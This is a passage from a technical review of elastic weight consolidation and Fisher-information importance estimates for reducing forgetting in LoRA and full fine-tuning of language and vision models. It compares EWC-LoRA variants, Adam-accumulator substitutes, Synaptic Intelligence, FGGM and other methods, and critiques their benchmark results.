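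The damage was much worse in another version of GPT-J, which was fine-tuned without EWC-LoRA. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions about housework fell from 77.8% to 51.3%, while fine-tuning with EWC-LoRA raised accuracy to 85.4%. This version scored only 16.5% on counting, far below the LoRA run, so it was probably fully fine-tuned. If so, the difference between it and the EWC-LoRA version reflects the combined effects of LoRA and the penalty.

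Perplexity can also miss the loss of a particular ability. With EWC-LoRA, GPT-J's perplexity rose by less than 3%, but its accuracy on a set of puzzles that require combining two facts fell from 40.5% to 26.1%. Its accuracy improved on seven other sets from the same puzzle collection. Xiang and colleagues did not test plain LoRA on these puzzles. The perplexity test also favours the penalty somewhat, because F was estimated from the same collection of text used in the test.

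Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sets of questions, on science, physical common sense and medicine. For GPT-J, LoRA raised perplexity from 3.28 to between 3.43 and 3.54, and the penalty removed 27% to 52% of the rise. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the new questions by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The benefit was smaller than Xiang and colleagues found.

The results for LLaMA 3.2-3B are harder to interpret. Perplexity was 4.94 before training and between 5.04 and 5.43 after LoRA. With EWC-LoRA it was 4.88 after the science questions and 4.79 after the medical ones, both better than before training. There is no reason to expect a penalty that pulls a model towards its old weights to improve on the old model, so something else about these runs probably contributed.

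### Which Fisher did Xiang and colleagues use?

Xiang and colleagues define F as the squared gradient of the loss on each sample, averaged over the samples. This is the empirical Fisher, and they cite Arumae and colleagues as the basis for using it. But Song and colleagues write that the method uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The notes on GitHub do not mention labels.

The equation is the better evidence because it comes from the people who computed the values. If it accurately describes their program, the values in the published file have the biases of the empirical Fisher, probably including the cross terms between tokens.

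Song and colleagues took more than a day to compute the Fisher information, which they attribute to an additional backward pass that the sampled labels require. But the empirical Fisher needs a backward pass too, so the choice of labels does not explain the long computation.

### Separate importance values for A and B

Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024), in *Online-LoRA*, reduced F itself by measuring the importance of the entries of A and B instead of the entries of W. They worked with image classifiers that learn from a continuous stream, see each image once and receive no signal when the task changes. When the loss levels off, their program merges the current adapter into the model and starts a new one. It estimates importance from four stored images, chosen for their high loss, and uses the penalty

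(λ/2) (Σ Ω_A A² + Σ Ω_B B²),

where Ω_A and Ω_B hold the importance values, and the squares and products apply entry by entry. The penalty pulls the entries of each new adapter towards zero.

For a classifier with 86.6 million weights, this approach needs only 147,456 importance values. Wei and colleagues compare that number with a full matrix of 86.6 million rows and columns, but ordinary EWC stores only the diagonal. The approach therefore stores about 590 times fewer values than ordinary EWC.

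However, the change in the model depends on the product of A and B. Suppose that each consists of a single number, that training on the old task left both at 1, and that the product has a Fisher value of 1. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is b times the gradient for the product, and the gradient for b is a times it. The separate Fisher values are then b² and a², which are both 1 here. Leaving out the factor of λ/2, the penalties for two possible changes are:

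| New values (a, b) | Product ba | Separate penalties added together | Penalty on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1, unchanged | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1.56 |

Moving to (2, 0.5) does not change the model, but the separate penalties are larger for this move than for the other. They omit the interaction between a and b, just as a diagonal Fisher omits interactions between weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two penalties usually differ for matrices too, except in special cases such as training only A or only B.

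The example is a weaker objection to Wei and colleagues' version, which penalizes distance from zero and updates the importance values during training. If those values are current, the pull on a is λb²a, the same as from a penalty of (λ/2)(ba)² on the product. Separate penalties on A and B also match a penalty on their product for any rank-1 adapter if gradients for different weights are uncorrelated. At higher ranks, the separate penalties omit interactions between the columns of B and between the rows of A.

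Separate Fisher values for A and B are a poor choice for someone fine-tuning a downloaded model once. LoRA starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so a Fisher pass at that point would assign zero importance to every entry of A. The values for B would depend on A's random initial entries. Useful values for A and B require an adapter that has already been trained, whereas F for the full weights can be computed before training starts.

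### Updating the Fisher after each task

The EWC-LoRA of Zheng and colleagues applies the penalty to the product, as Xiang and colleagues do, but recalculates the importance values as the model learns a sequence of tasks. For each task, it goes through four steps:

1. Start a new adapter, with BA equal to zero.
2. Train the adapter with the penalty (λ/2) Σ F_i h_i².
3. Compute squared gradients for the full weights on the new task's data, and add them to 0.9 times the existing F.
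4. Merge BA into the model's weights, which become the next anchors, and discard the task's data.

The combined method is online EWC with a low-rank update, so its storage stays constant as tasks are added, while methods that keep an adapter for each task need more space for every new task.

In their experiments, F starts at zero, so the first task has no penalty. The method therefore protects what the model learns on earlier tasks from later ones, but not what it knew before the sequence began. With a single dataset, it is the same as LoRA. Protecting a downloaded model's existing abilities would require starting with a Fisher estimated from suitable text. For a single round of fine-tuning, that would be the same as the method of Xiang and colleagues.

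Zheng and colleagues object that a Fisher computed on the pretrained weights includes directions associated with the frozen weights, which are irrelevant to training. But they also prove that the gradient for W equals the gradient for BA, since W is a constant plus BA. The Fishers for W and BA are therefore identical at the same weights and on the same data. Any difference in results must come from when they compute the Fisher and which data they use.

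### The comparison on images

Most of the evidence for this method comes from ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 86.6 million weights. Zheng and colleagues tested the choices on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the model learning ten classes at a time. They measured stability as the share of each earlier task's best accuracy that remained at the end. They measured plasticity by dividing the accuracy on each new task by that of a model trained on that task alone.

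| Importance values | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% | 0 GB |
| The same for every weight | 83.02% | 92.26% | 94.63% | – |
| Computed once, in advance | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% | 1 GB |
| Separate for A and B | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% | 4 GB |
| For the product, updated after each task | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% | 6 GB |

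The uniform penalty improved stability but reduced plasticity by as much, so it did no better overall than plain LoRA. Updating the Fisher for the product gave the highest stability and nearly the highest plasticity. It scored 1.5 points higher than using separate values, a difference of nearly four times the standard error if the five runs of each method were independent.

The low score for the fixed Fisher is weak evidence about how well Xiang and colleagues' method works. Zheng and colleagues computed that Fisher on images the model was about to learn. Xiang and colleagues computed theirs on text like the model's pretraining data, to preserve abilities it already had. The image test doesn't measure whether a method preserves those abilities.

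Nearly all of the added 4 or 6 GB of memory must be working memory, since a 32-bit diagonal for all 86.6 million weights takes only 0.35 GB, and separate values for A and B would take less than 10 MB even with an adapter on every matrix. Working memory depends on the program and the batch size of 128, so the 4 and 6 GB figures cannot be scaled up to estimate the storage for a language model.

The updated penalty also beat plain LoRA on three other image collections. Final accuracy was 3.7 points higher on DomainNet (345 classes in six visual styles), 8.0 higher on ImageNet-R and 19.9 higher on ImageNet-A (photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong). But on ImageNet-R, a method with task-specific adapters scored almost six points higher than EWC-LoRA.

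Lowering LoRA's rank also reduces forgetting, without any Fisher pass. In plain LoRA runs on ImageNet-R, lowering the rank from 16 to 1 raised stability from 74.2% to 82.0% and reduced plasticity by almost five points. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives a similar pattern from a simplified mathematical model with two tasks. In that model, raising the rank helps the second task only until the rank matches that task's complexity, while forgetting of the first task continues to grow. However, lowering the rank does not fully replace the penalty, since plain LoRA at rank 1 reached 83.7% on CIFAR-100, about four points below EWC-LoRA at rank 10.

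### Time, and the choice of estimator

The updated penalty added very little to the reported training time. An average CIFAR-100 task took 10 minutes 31 seconds with the penalty, compared with 10 minutes 22 seconds for plain LoRA. On DomainNet, the times were 33 minutes 10 seconds with the penalty and 32 minutes 8 seconds with plain LoRA.

These differences are surprisingly small. Training on a DomainNet task makes five passes over its images in 32 minutes, so one more pass to estimate F should take about six minutes, not one. The estimate may have used only some of the images, or the timing may have omitted part of the work. Six minutes would still be a modest addition, but for a short fine-tuning run that makes only one pass over its data, a Fisher pass over the same data would about double the total time.

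Zheng and colleagues, who include van de Ven, also tested his advice to compute the exact Fisher on a few hundred examples:

| CIFAR-100 | Exact, 500 images | Empirical, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 88.28% | 87.91% |
| Best λ | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Training time per task | about 14 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| Memory | about 20 GB | about 24 GB |

The exact Fisher on all the images gave 88.32%, and the sampled Fisher gave 88.10%. The ranking agrees with van de Ven's earlier results, but the difference between the highest and lowest results is smaller than the standard deviation of the empirical version's runs, 0.57 points. Using 500 images instead of all of them made almost no difference, so it may be possible to shorten a Fisher pass. The exact version is practical here only because there are at most 100 possible labels.

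The two methods called EWC-LoRA also use very different values of λ. Zheng and colleagues used 10 million throughout their main image experiments, while Xiang and colleagues used 0.5 for GPT-Neo and 2 for GPT-J.

### Tests on small language models

Zheng and colleagues also trained T5-large (about 770 million weights) and LLaMA-3.2-1B (about 1.2 billion) on four text-classification tasks in sequence, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging the sentiment of product reviews. They compared EWC-LoRA with O-LoRA, which steers each task's update into directions at right angles to earlier ones, and with TreeLoRA, which organizes adapters by the similarity of the tasks' gradients. The table gives average accuracy after the last task for three task orders.

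| Model and method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, O-LoRA | 75.69% | 74.92% | 74.40% | 75.01% |
| T5-large, EWC-LoRA | 78.01% | 76.85% | 74.30% | 76.39% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, O-LoRA | 56.96% | 55.74% | 67.32% | 60.01% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, TreeLoRA | 58.54% | 56.96% | 65.42% | 60.30% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, EWC-LoRA | 61.17% | 60.47% | 67.61% | 63.08% |

EWC-LoRA had the best average on both models, by 1.4 points on T5-large and 2.8 on LLaMA. Changing the task order moved its LLaMA score by up to seven points, so the three orders tested are a small sample. The comparison has no plain LoRA run, so the penalty's contribution cannot be separated from LoRA's. Because all four tasks ask the model to choose from a short list of labels, the scores do not measure whether training weakened its ability to write, reason or recall facts.

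## Can importance be estimated more cheaply?

The EWC penalty can use any set of importance values, so an estimate that takes less compute or memory can replace the Fisher if it ranks the weights about as well, even if its values are on a different scale. Researchers have proposed reusing numbers that training already produces, choosing which weights to freeze, and changing the optimizer. A simpler option is to keep the Fisher and store less of it.

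### Reusing Adam's squared-gradient accumulator

Kingma and Ba remarked that v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but they offered no evidence. Li and colleagues tested the idea and named this substitute for the Fisher diagonal the "Squisher". It takes less than a second to obtain because its values already exist when training ends.

The accumulator differs from the sampled Fisher in four ways:

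- It uses the labels in the data, like the empirical Fisher.
- It squares the average gradient of a whole batch, whereas the Fisher averages the squares of separate gradients.
- It includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights had other values. With Adam's usual β₂ of 0.999, a step's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 further steps. (Li and colleagues put this at about 10,000 steps, which would require a β₂ of 0.9999.)
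- It is smaller by a factor of roughly B, the number of examples in a batch.

Multiplying v by B corrects the scale, but not the error from averaging before squaring. If a weight's gradients have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, their average square is 1.01, but B × v is about 2.3 with a batch size of 128 and about 42 with a batch size of 4,096. For a second weight with the same spread but an average gradient of zero, B × v is about 1 at either size. At the larger batch size, the first weight would therefore appear 42 times as important as the second, when the two are almost equally important, and no choice of λ can correct that.

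This error shrinks as training converges, as it does with the batched empirical Fisher. Developers of language models often stop pretraining while the loss is still falling, and their batches contain thousands of texts, so the accumulator may be less accurate for these models than for small networks.

Li and colleagues tested the accumulator in EWC on three image benchmarks, telling the network at test time which task each image belonged to. The networks had 478,410 weights for Split MNIST, 2,126,100 for shuffled MNIST (ten pixel orders), and 393,088 for Split CIFAR-100 (ten tasks of ten classes).

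| Importance values | Split MNIST | Shuffled MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no EWC) | 95.93% | 78.17% | 61.82% |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.59% | 94.55% | 75.96% |
| Accumulator, rescaled | 98.59% | 94.47% | 75.30% |
| Accumulator, with the Fisher's λ | 98.85% | 92.05% | 61.53% |
| Accumulator, β₂ = 0.95 | 98.66% | 93.37% | 72.80% |
| Summed gradients, squared after training | 99.46% | 95.59% | 75.38% |
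| Total time for the Fisher passes | 332 s | 15,216 s | 1,246 s |

After rescaling, the accumulator came within a point of the Fisher on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues write that it did slightly better than the Fisher, but it did slightly worse in their own figures. The difference is small compared with the benefit of EWC on the two harder benchmarks.

Rescaling made a large difference on Split CIFAR-100. When Li and colleagues kept the λ they had used for the Fisher, the penalty was so weak that accuracy was no better than without EWC. They got the best results by multiplying v by N, the number of examples in the Fisher pass, although the theory suggests multiplying by B. They have no formal justification for N and recommend it only as a starting point for the search.

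The time savings look large partly because most of the Fisher program's running time was overhead, even in the four hours of passes on shuffled MNIST.

The accumulator did much worse in one test, where the network had to identify both the digit and its pixel order on shuffled MNIST. Accuracy was 46.73% without EWC, 48.25% with the Fisher and 29.64% with the accumulator. EWC generally does poorly in this kind of test, and a badly chosen λ might explain the drop, but the accumulator is evidently not a safe replacement for the Fisher in every setting.

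Li and colleagues also tried the accumulator on larger models, though not for EWC. In one test, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, kept only the changes to the most important weights and reset the rest. The average score across language tasks was 82.4 when they chose the weights using the Fisher, 82.3 when they used the accumulator and 73.2 when they chose at random.

In another test, they merged eight fine-tuned versions of T5-Large, counting important weights more heavily in the average. Accuracy was 58.0% with the accumulator, 53.6% with the Fisher and 48.5% with a plain average. But when they merged the best checkpoint of each version instead of the last, accuracy was 59.0% with the Fisher and 55.1% with the accumulator. They suspect that the accumulator needs more training steps than some of those checkpoints had. These results suggest that the accumulator can rank a language model's weights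 usefully, but they don't show how well it would work in an EWC penalty.

### Who has the accumulator?

The accumulator v for a model's old abilities comes from the training run that produced them. Li and colleagues note that developers do not usually share the optimizer's state, so someone who downloads a language model gets the weights without v. Fine-tuning creates a new accumulator, but it is computed from the new data.

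If developers did publish v, downloading it would make the Fisher pass unnecessary but wouldn't save storage, because v is as large as a 32-bit F. Its quality would also depend on how they had trained the model. Developers often set β₂ to 0.95 when pretraining language models, so v averages over only about the last 20 steps. If each batch gradient follows a bell curve around zero, the random error in v is then about 23%, compared with 3% when β₂ is 0.999. On Split CIFAR-100, lowering β₂ to 0.95 reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

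A user could also build an accumulator by running Adam over general text with a learning rate of zero. But this amounts to a Fisher pass that averages the gradients of each batch before squaring them. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) calls that averaging incorrect and computes a separate gradient for each example. The criticism applies only when the labels come from the data, and the second-to-last row of the table suggests that even then the error does little harm in small, fully trained networks.

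The accumulator is most useful to someone who trains the same model on a sequence of tasks, since each run supplies the importance values for the next. With LoRA, however, Adam tracks only the entries of A and B. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) assigns importance values to these entries in its version of online EWC, and an accumulator could supply those values directly. But as already described, separate penalties on A and B can penalize changes that leave their product the same.

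### Adding up importance during training

Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, measures how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss as the model learned. When a training step moves weight i by a small amount Δθ_i, the loss changes by about g_i Δθ_i, where g_i is the weight's gradient. The method adds up these contributions over the whole run and divides by the square of the total distance moved:

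ω_i = −Σ g_i Δθ_i

Ω_i = ω_i / (D_i² + ξ)

D_i is the distance between the weight's first and last values, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ω_i then replaces F_i in the penalty.

Dividing by the squared distance gives the right penalty when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the loss is ½h(θ − θ*)², where h is the curvature, and training moves the weight a distance D to the minimum at θ*. The loss falls by ½hD², so dividing by D² gives Ω = ½h. The penalty Ω(θ − θ*)² then reproduces the old loss exactly, without a Fisher pass.

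Real gradients are noisy, which changes what the sum measures. Ignoring the averaging in m, Adam moves a weight by about −ηg/√v at each step. The weight's contribution is then ηg²/√v, which averages about η√v. Synaptic Intelligence therefore sums something like the square root of v, Adam's squared-gradient accumulator. This agrees with Benzing's result, cited in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026), that the method's importance values are closely related to the square root of the Fisher information. With the square root, a weight with 100 times the Fisher value of another is only ten times as important.

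The calculation needs no extra gradients, but it must store the running total ω_i and the starting value for every weight, so in full fine-tuning it uses about as much memory as F and the anchors. It also has to follow training from the beginning, which is impossible if someone else has already pretrained the model.

Song and colleagues work around this by first fine-tuning the downloaded model with LoRA on general text from the Pile and recording the importance values. They then fine-tune it on the new subject, penalizing changes from the weights it had after the first run.

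Since LoRA never computes a gradient for the full matrix W, they construct a substitute from the gradients g_B and g_A of the two thin matrices:

g̃ = g_B A + B g_A − η g_B g_A

This is the gradient that would have produced the same change in BA if training had updated W directly. Each step equals −ηg̃, so its contribution to ω_i is the squared step divided by η. A weight's importance therefore depends only on how it moved. Ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction give an importance of 0.1/1² = 0.1, before dividing by η. Six steps forward and four back give 0.1/0.2² = 2.5, 25 times as much. Such back-and-forth movement may indicate a steep loss, but it may also come from noisy gradients.

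Song and colleagues also adjust the penalty for each layer according to the overall size of its importance values. They found the largest values in the value matrices of the first four layers and the last layer, while the query matrices mattered less.

The table compares their method with Xiang and colleagues' EWC-LoRA. Each cell gives perplexity on the Pile, then accuracy on the new questions.

| Model and method | Science | Physical common sense | Medicine |
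|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, EWC-LoRA | 4.88 / 96.30% | 4.98 / 48.45% | 4.79 / 56.39% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, Pile run, then LoRA | 5.31 / 96.10% | 5.58 / 46.91% | 5.15 / 53.12% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, Song and colleagues | 4.64 / 97.10% | 4.90 / 51.14% | 4.64 / 55.80% |
| GPT-J, EWC-LoRA | 3.38 / 96.10% | 3.47 / 49.40% | 3.38 / 36.48% |
| GPT-J, Pile run, then LoRA | 3.39 / 96.20% | 3.52 / 49.51% | 3.37 / 33.66% |
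| GPT-J, Song and colleagues | 3.35 / 96.80% | 3.40 / 50.49% | 3.34 / 36.10% |

Their method had lower perplexity than EWC-LoRA in all six comparisons and higher accuracy in four, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence. The questions on physical common sense have two answer choices each, and every score on them is close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the science questions, LLaMA already scored 95.1% before any training.

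The perplexity comparison favours their method because the preliminary run trained the model on the same collection they used to test for forgetting. Their penalty then held the weights near the result of that run, whereas EWC-LoRA held them near the original model. This probably helps explain why LLaMA ended with lower perplexity than the 4.94 it had before training. A fairer test would give EWC-LoRA the same preliminary run.

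With the preliminary run on the Pile but no penalty, LLaMA's perplexity after training on the science questions was 5.31 and GPT-J's was 3.39. Adding the penalty lowered these figures to 4.64 and 3.35. Removing only the adjustment for each layer raised them to 4.75 and 3.36, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the penalty. Song and colleagues did not try a uniform penalty after the same preliminary run, so it is unclear how much the individual importance values mattered.

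They report that their method estimates importance about 20 times faster than EWC-LoRA and needs much less storage. The speed-up is measured against the 27-hour Fisher pass, which an efficient program could shorten to a few hours or less. The storage saving comes from covering only the query and value matrices, and a Fisher file could also be limited to those.

### Choosing which weights may change

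*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher to decide which weights to freeze. It computes the Fisher on the new task's data and trains only the weights with the highest values, which are the ones the new task depends on. EWC instead protects the weights that the old behaviour depends on. FGGM needs no old data, penalty or anchors, and it can discard the Fisher values once it has chosen the weights.

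But FGGM doesn't measure which weights the old behaviour depends on. If a weight is important to both English grammar and the new task, FGGM lets it move freely, whereas EWC would hold it back. FGGM also needs a Fisher pass for every new task, though memory is less of a problem than with LoRA because a machine that can handle full fine-tuning has room for the pass.

Tan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2 on the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark for continual learning. The tasks include summarizing meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German text. They measured general ability by averaging scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

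| Method | General ability | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| EWC | 50.81 | 49.69 |
| Replay | 53.66 | 51.64 |
| LoRA | 49.48 | 43.02 |
| FGGM, 50% of weights trainable | 53.81 | 49.56 |
| FGGM, 30% trainable | 55.75 | 46.00 |
| FGGM, 10% trainable | 57.65 | 40.12 |

The printed formula would leave 70% of the weights trainable at the main setting, but the text gives 30%, and the trend in the results supports the text.

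At that setting, FGGM scored almost five points higher than plain fine-tuning on general ability but three points lower on the new tasks. The setting with half the weights trainable looks better, since it beat plain fine-tuning on both measures. It also matched EWC on the new tasks and scored three points higher than EWC on general ability.

This is not a good test of whether EWC can protect general ability. Tan and colleagues describe EWC as using data from earlier TRACE tasks, so its Fisher values probably measured importance for those tasks, not for general knowledge. That would explain why EWC scored the same as plain fine-tuning on the general tests. Tan and colleagues also do not report λ. FGGM's general score is hard to interpret too, because it rose above the original model's. TRACE includes arithmetic and science questions, so some of the gain may come from learning rather than retention.

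On a model with 7 billion weights, FGGM scored 70.83 on general ability and 60.77 on the new tasks. MIGU, an earlier method that chooses weights by the size of a layer's outputs, scored 68.92 and 58.66. Tan and colleagues did not report results for plain fine-tuning or EWC at that size.

### Reducing forgetting without importance values

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that when the training data changes subject, much of the resulting forgetting comes from the model's output layer. This layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. At each position in a text, training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. Tokens that rarely appear in the new data therefore receive many tiny gradients that push their scores down.

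Adam turns these tiny gradients into large steps because it divides m by √v + ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and another has a steady gradient of 10⁻². With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, both move by about the learning rate per step. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the second weight moves almost as far as before, but the first moves only about a hundredth as far.

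Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, without using old data or reducing what the model learned. It takes no extra memory or computation, so anyone doing full fine-tuning could try it before estimating Fisher information. It would probably have no effect on an ordinary LoRA run, which leaves the output layer frozen. The change has to be in place during training, because repairing the output layer afterwards damaged old abilities.

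For LoRA, *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) adds a penalty based on Rényi-2 entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. The aim is to make fuller use of the adapter's capacity. The experiments include models with up to 32 billion weights, and measure perplexity on the new task and on separate samples of code and Wikipedia text. In one set of runs, the results were:

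| Penalty strength | New task | Code | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard LoRA) | 16.82 | 3.18 | 14.54 |
| 0.01 | 16.61 | 2.97 | 12.71 |
| 0.1 | 18.83 | 2.96 | 12.40 |
| 1 | 20.09 | 2.96 | 12.03 |

The weakest penalty improved all three measures and accounted for most of the improvement on code and Wikipedia. Stronger penalties mainly made the new task harder to learn. In another set of runs, where LoRA's perplexity on the new task was only 1.83, a penalty strength of 0.01 again improved all three measures.

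These results weaken the case for a Fisher pass that rests only on plain LoRA's forgetting. An EWC penalty should also be compared with methods that take no extra pass and store no importance values. However, changing ε or penalizing the adapter's shape cannot target a particular ability, whereas a user who wants to protect medical knowledge with EWC can estimate F from medical text.

### Storing less of the Fisher

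Estimating F from fewer examples worked well for image classifiers and for RoBERTa. It shortens the Fisher pass, but the file stays the same size because F still has one entry per weight.

Storing each value of F less precisely reduces its size. Storing the logarithm of each value avoids the rounding to zero that ordinary 16-bit numbers can cause. A single byte can represent 256 levels, and if these are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹² to 1, rounding changes a value by at most 6%. F for a 7-billion-weight model would then take 7 GB instead of 28 GB. With four bits per value, it would take 3.5 GB, but rounding could make a value up to 2.5 times too large or too small.

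Indirect evidence suggests that EWC would still work despite such errors. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's absolute-value penalty shrinks the differences between weights far more than rounding to one byte would, yet it protected the old task almost as well as EWC. Synaptic Intelligence shrinks them in a similar way. But Li and colleagues found that a uniform penalty, which removes the differences altogether, did significantly worse than either the Fisher or the accumulator.

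Storing one importance value per group of weights saves more memory. A natural group is a row of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that feed one output of the layer. With rows of about 4,096 weights, a 7-billion-weight model needs 1.7 million values, or 7 MB in 32-bit numbers.

Adding up each layer's squared gradients by row during the Fisher pass would also let the pass run on a smaller GPU. The layer-by-layer pass would need about 14.4 GB plus activations instead of 42 GB, so a 24 GB card that can train the model with LoRA could run it too. The pass would take about as long as before, because the program still has to compute every gradient.

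The LoRA penalty would become simpler too. If b_r is row r of B, the change in row r of the full matrix is b_r A, and the penalty is

λ Σ_r F_r b_r (A Aᵀ) b_rᵀ.

At rank 8, A Aᵀ is an 8 by 8 matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, evaluating this penalty takes about a million operations, while forming the product BA alone takes about 270 million.

However, a row's average hides differences within it. Suppose one weight in a row has a Fisher value of 4 and the other 99 each have a value of 0.04. The average is 0.08, so the important weight gets a fiftieth of the protection it should, and the others get twice as much as they need. This matters less with LoRA, which already limits how selectively the penalty can act within a row.

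FGGM provides the most direct evidence on language models. Tan and colleagues sum the Fisher values in each row before choosing which weights to train. When they used each weight's own value instead, general ability fell from 55.75 to 54.85 and the score on new tasks fell from 46.00 to 45.72. Summing by column lowered the scores further, to 53.16 and 43.15. They argue that summing by row reduces noise and keeps together weights that do the same job.

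The differences between row averages and separate values are small, but FGGM uses these estimates to freeze weights according to the new task's needs. An EWC penalty would use them to protect old behaviour, where the loss of detail could matter more. Anyone with a complete Fisher file, such as the one jiannanx published for GPT-J, could easily test this directly by averaging the file by row and repeating the same fine-tuning run with both versions.

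## Does the penalty preserve what a language model could do?

At a high enough λ, EWC preserves every old ability because it keeps the weights at their old values, but the model then learns nothing new. A tiny learning rate would have the same effect. A retention score therefore means little without a score on the new task.

### What a fair test needs

The earlier example with two weights shows how far a retention score can mislead. Their Fisher values were 4 and 0.04, and the new task would have moved each weight by 1. Here are the Fisher penalty from that example and two uniform penalties of different strengths:

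| Penalty | New-task loss | Estimated old-task cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher values, λ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Uniform, strength 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Uniform, strength 8 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

When the uniform penalty is weak enough for the model to learn the new task as well as it does under the Fisher penalty, it harms the old task almost four times as much. The strong uniform penalty harms the old task only about a quarter as much as the Fisher penalty, but it removed just a fifth of the new task's starting loss of 1, while the Fisher penalty removed two-thirds. Researchers therefore need to run each method at several strengths and compare runs that learned the new task about equally well.

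The most useful comparison for EWC is an unweighted penalty, which sets every F_i to the same value. Any advantage EWC has over it must therefore come from the importance values. The unweighted penalty needs the anchors but no Fisher pass or Fisher file. With LoRA, an unweighted penalty on BA requires no extra storage.

A run with identical settings and λ = 0 is just as necessary, because without it a benefit of gentler training can be mistaken for a benefit of the penalty. The test of old abilities should also include material unlike the text used to estimate F.

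### Early results on BERT-sized models

Thorne and Vlachos (2020) compared EWC with an unweighted penalty in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. They trained BERT on the FEVER fact-checking data, then fine-tuned it on about 700 examples designed to stop it from guessing the answer from the claim alone. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on FEVER from 86.9% to 78.8% and gave 87.1% accuracy on the new kind of example. The unweighted penalty gave 79.9% on FEVER and 86.7% on the new kind, while EWC gave 82.2% and 85.1%. EWC therefore preserved more accuracy on FEVER but learned slightly less from the new examples, as it also did with RoBERTa. A stronger unweighted penalty might have closed some of the gap on FEVER, but Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's results, described earlier, also favoured the Fisher values.

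### Teaching Gemma2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris and colleagues applied EWC to all the weights of a much larger model, the chat version of the 2-billion-weight Gemma2. They trained it on the first tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a collection of web pages, and used empirical Fisher values from MMLU as the importance values. They tested six values of λ: 0, 100, 1,000, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹². Each setting took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours.

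They then tested the models in English and Lithuanian on seven benchmarks covering school science (ARC-Easy), reading comprehension (Belebele), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), academic knowledge (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

Without the penalty, accuracy dropped significantly, often below the original model's. With EWC, the model kept its English accuracy on all seven benchmarks. In Lithuanian, it improved on all but Belebele and TruthfulQA. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped with Lithuanian questions because it protected knowledge that the model needs in both languages.

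Mathematics is the most informative case. The Lithuanian web pages contain little of it, and training on them without the penalty damaged the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. The model kept that ability when λ was above 10⁶. The MMLU questions used to estimate F include some mathematics, but they are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K problems take several steps to solve. The penalty therefore seems to have protected more than the ability to answer that exact kind of question.

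It is less clear how much Lithuanian the model learned at those settings. At λ = 10¹² its accuracy was close to the original model's in both languages, probably because the weights had hardly moved. To measure fluency, Šliogeris and colleagues used another model, trained on Lithuanian, to calculate the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity was low for λ below 10⁹ and tended to rise as the penalty grew stronger, though bland or repetitive text can also have low perplexity. If the measure is roughly right, the best λ probably lies between 10⁶ and 10⁹, but they tested nothing in between.

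The experiment shows that EWC can work on a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the Fisher values are necessary. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with an unweighted penalty, replay or any other method, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are missing. They also used a learning rate of 0.0002, which is high for training all the weights of a finished chat model. A lower rate might have prevented some of the damage without any penalty.

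The MMLU result is the weakest evidence of the seven because the Fisher values also came from MMLU. The other six benchmarks are better, but they too consist mostly of short questions, so they show little about other abilities, such as holding a long conversation.

### A comparison with an unweighted penalty on Llama

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, made several of the comparisons missing from the Gemma2 experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA for 300 steps, using LoRA with a rank of 32. To measure forgetting, they calculated how much the model's loss on the correct answers changed on five other benchmarks, and averaged the absolute changes. For each method they tried several settings and reported the one whose new-task loss was closest to that of their own method. The results are averages of three runs:

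| Method | Forgetting | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Lin and Sun's feature penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| LoRA on the top 16 layers only | 0.404 | 0.924 |

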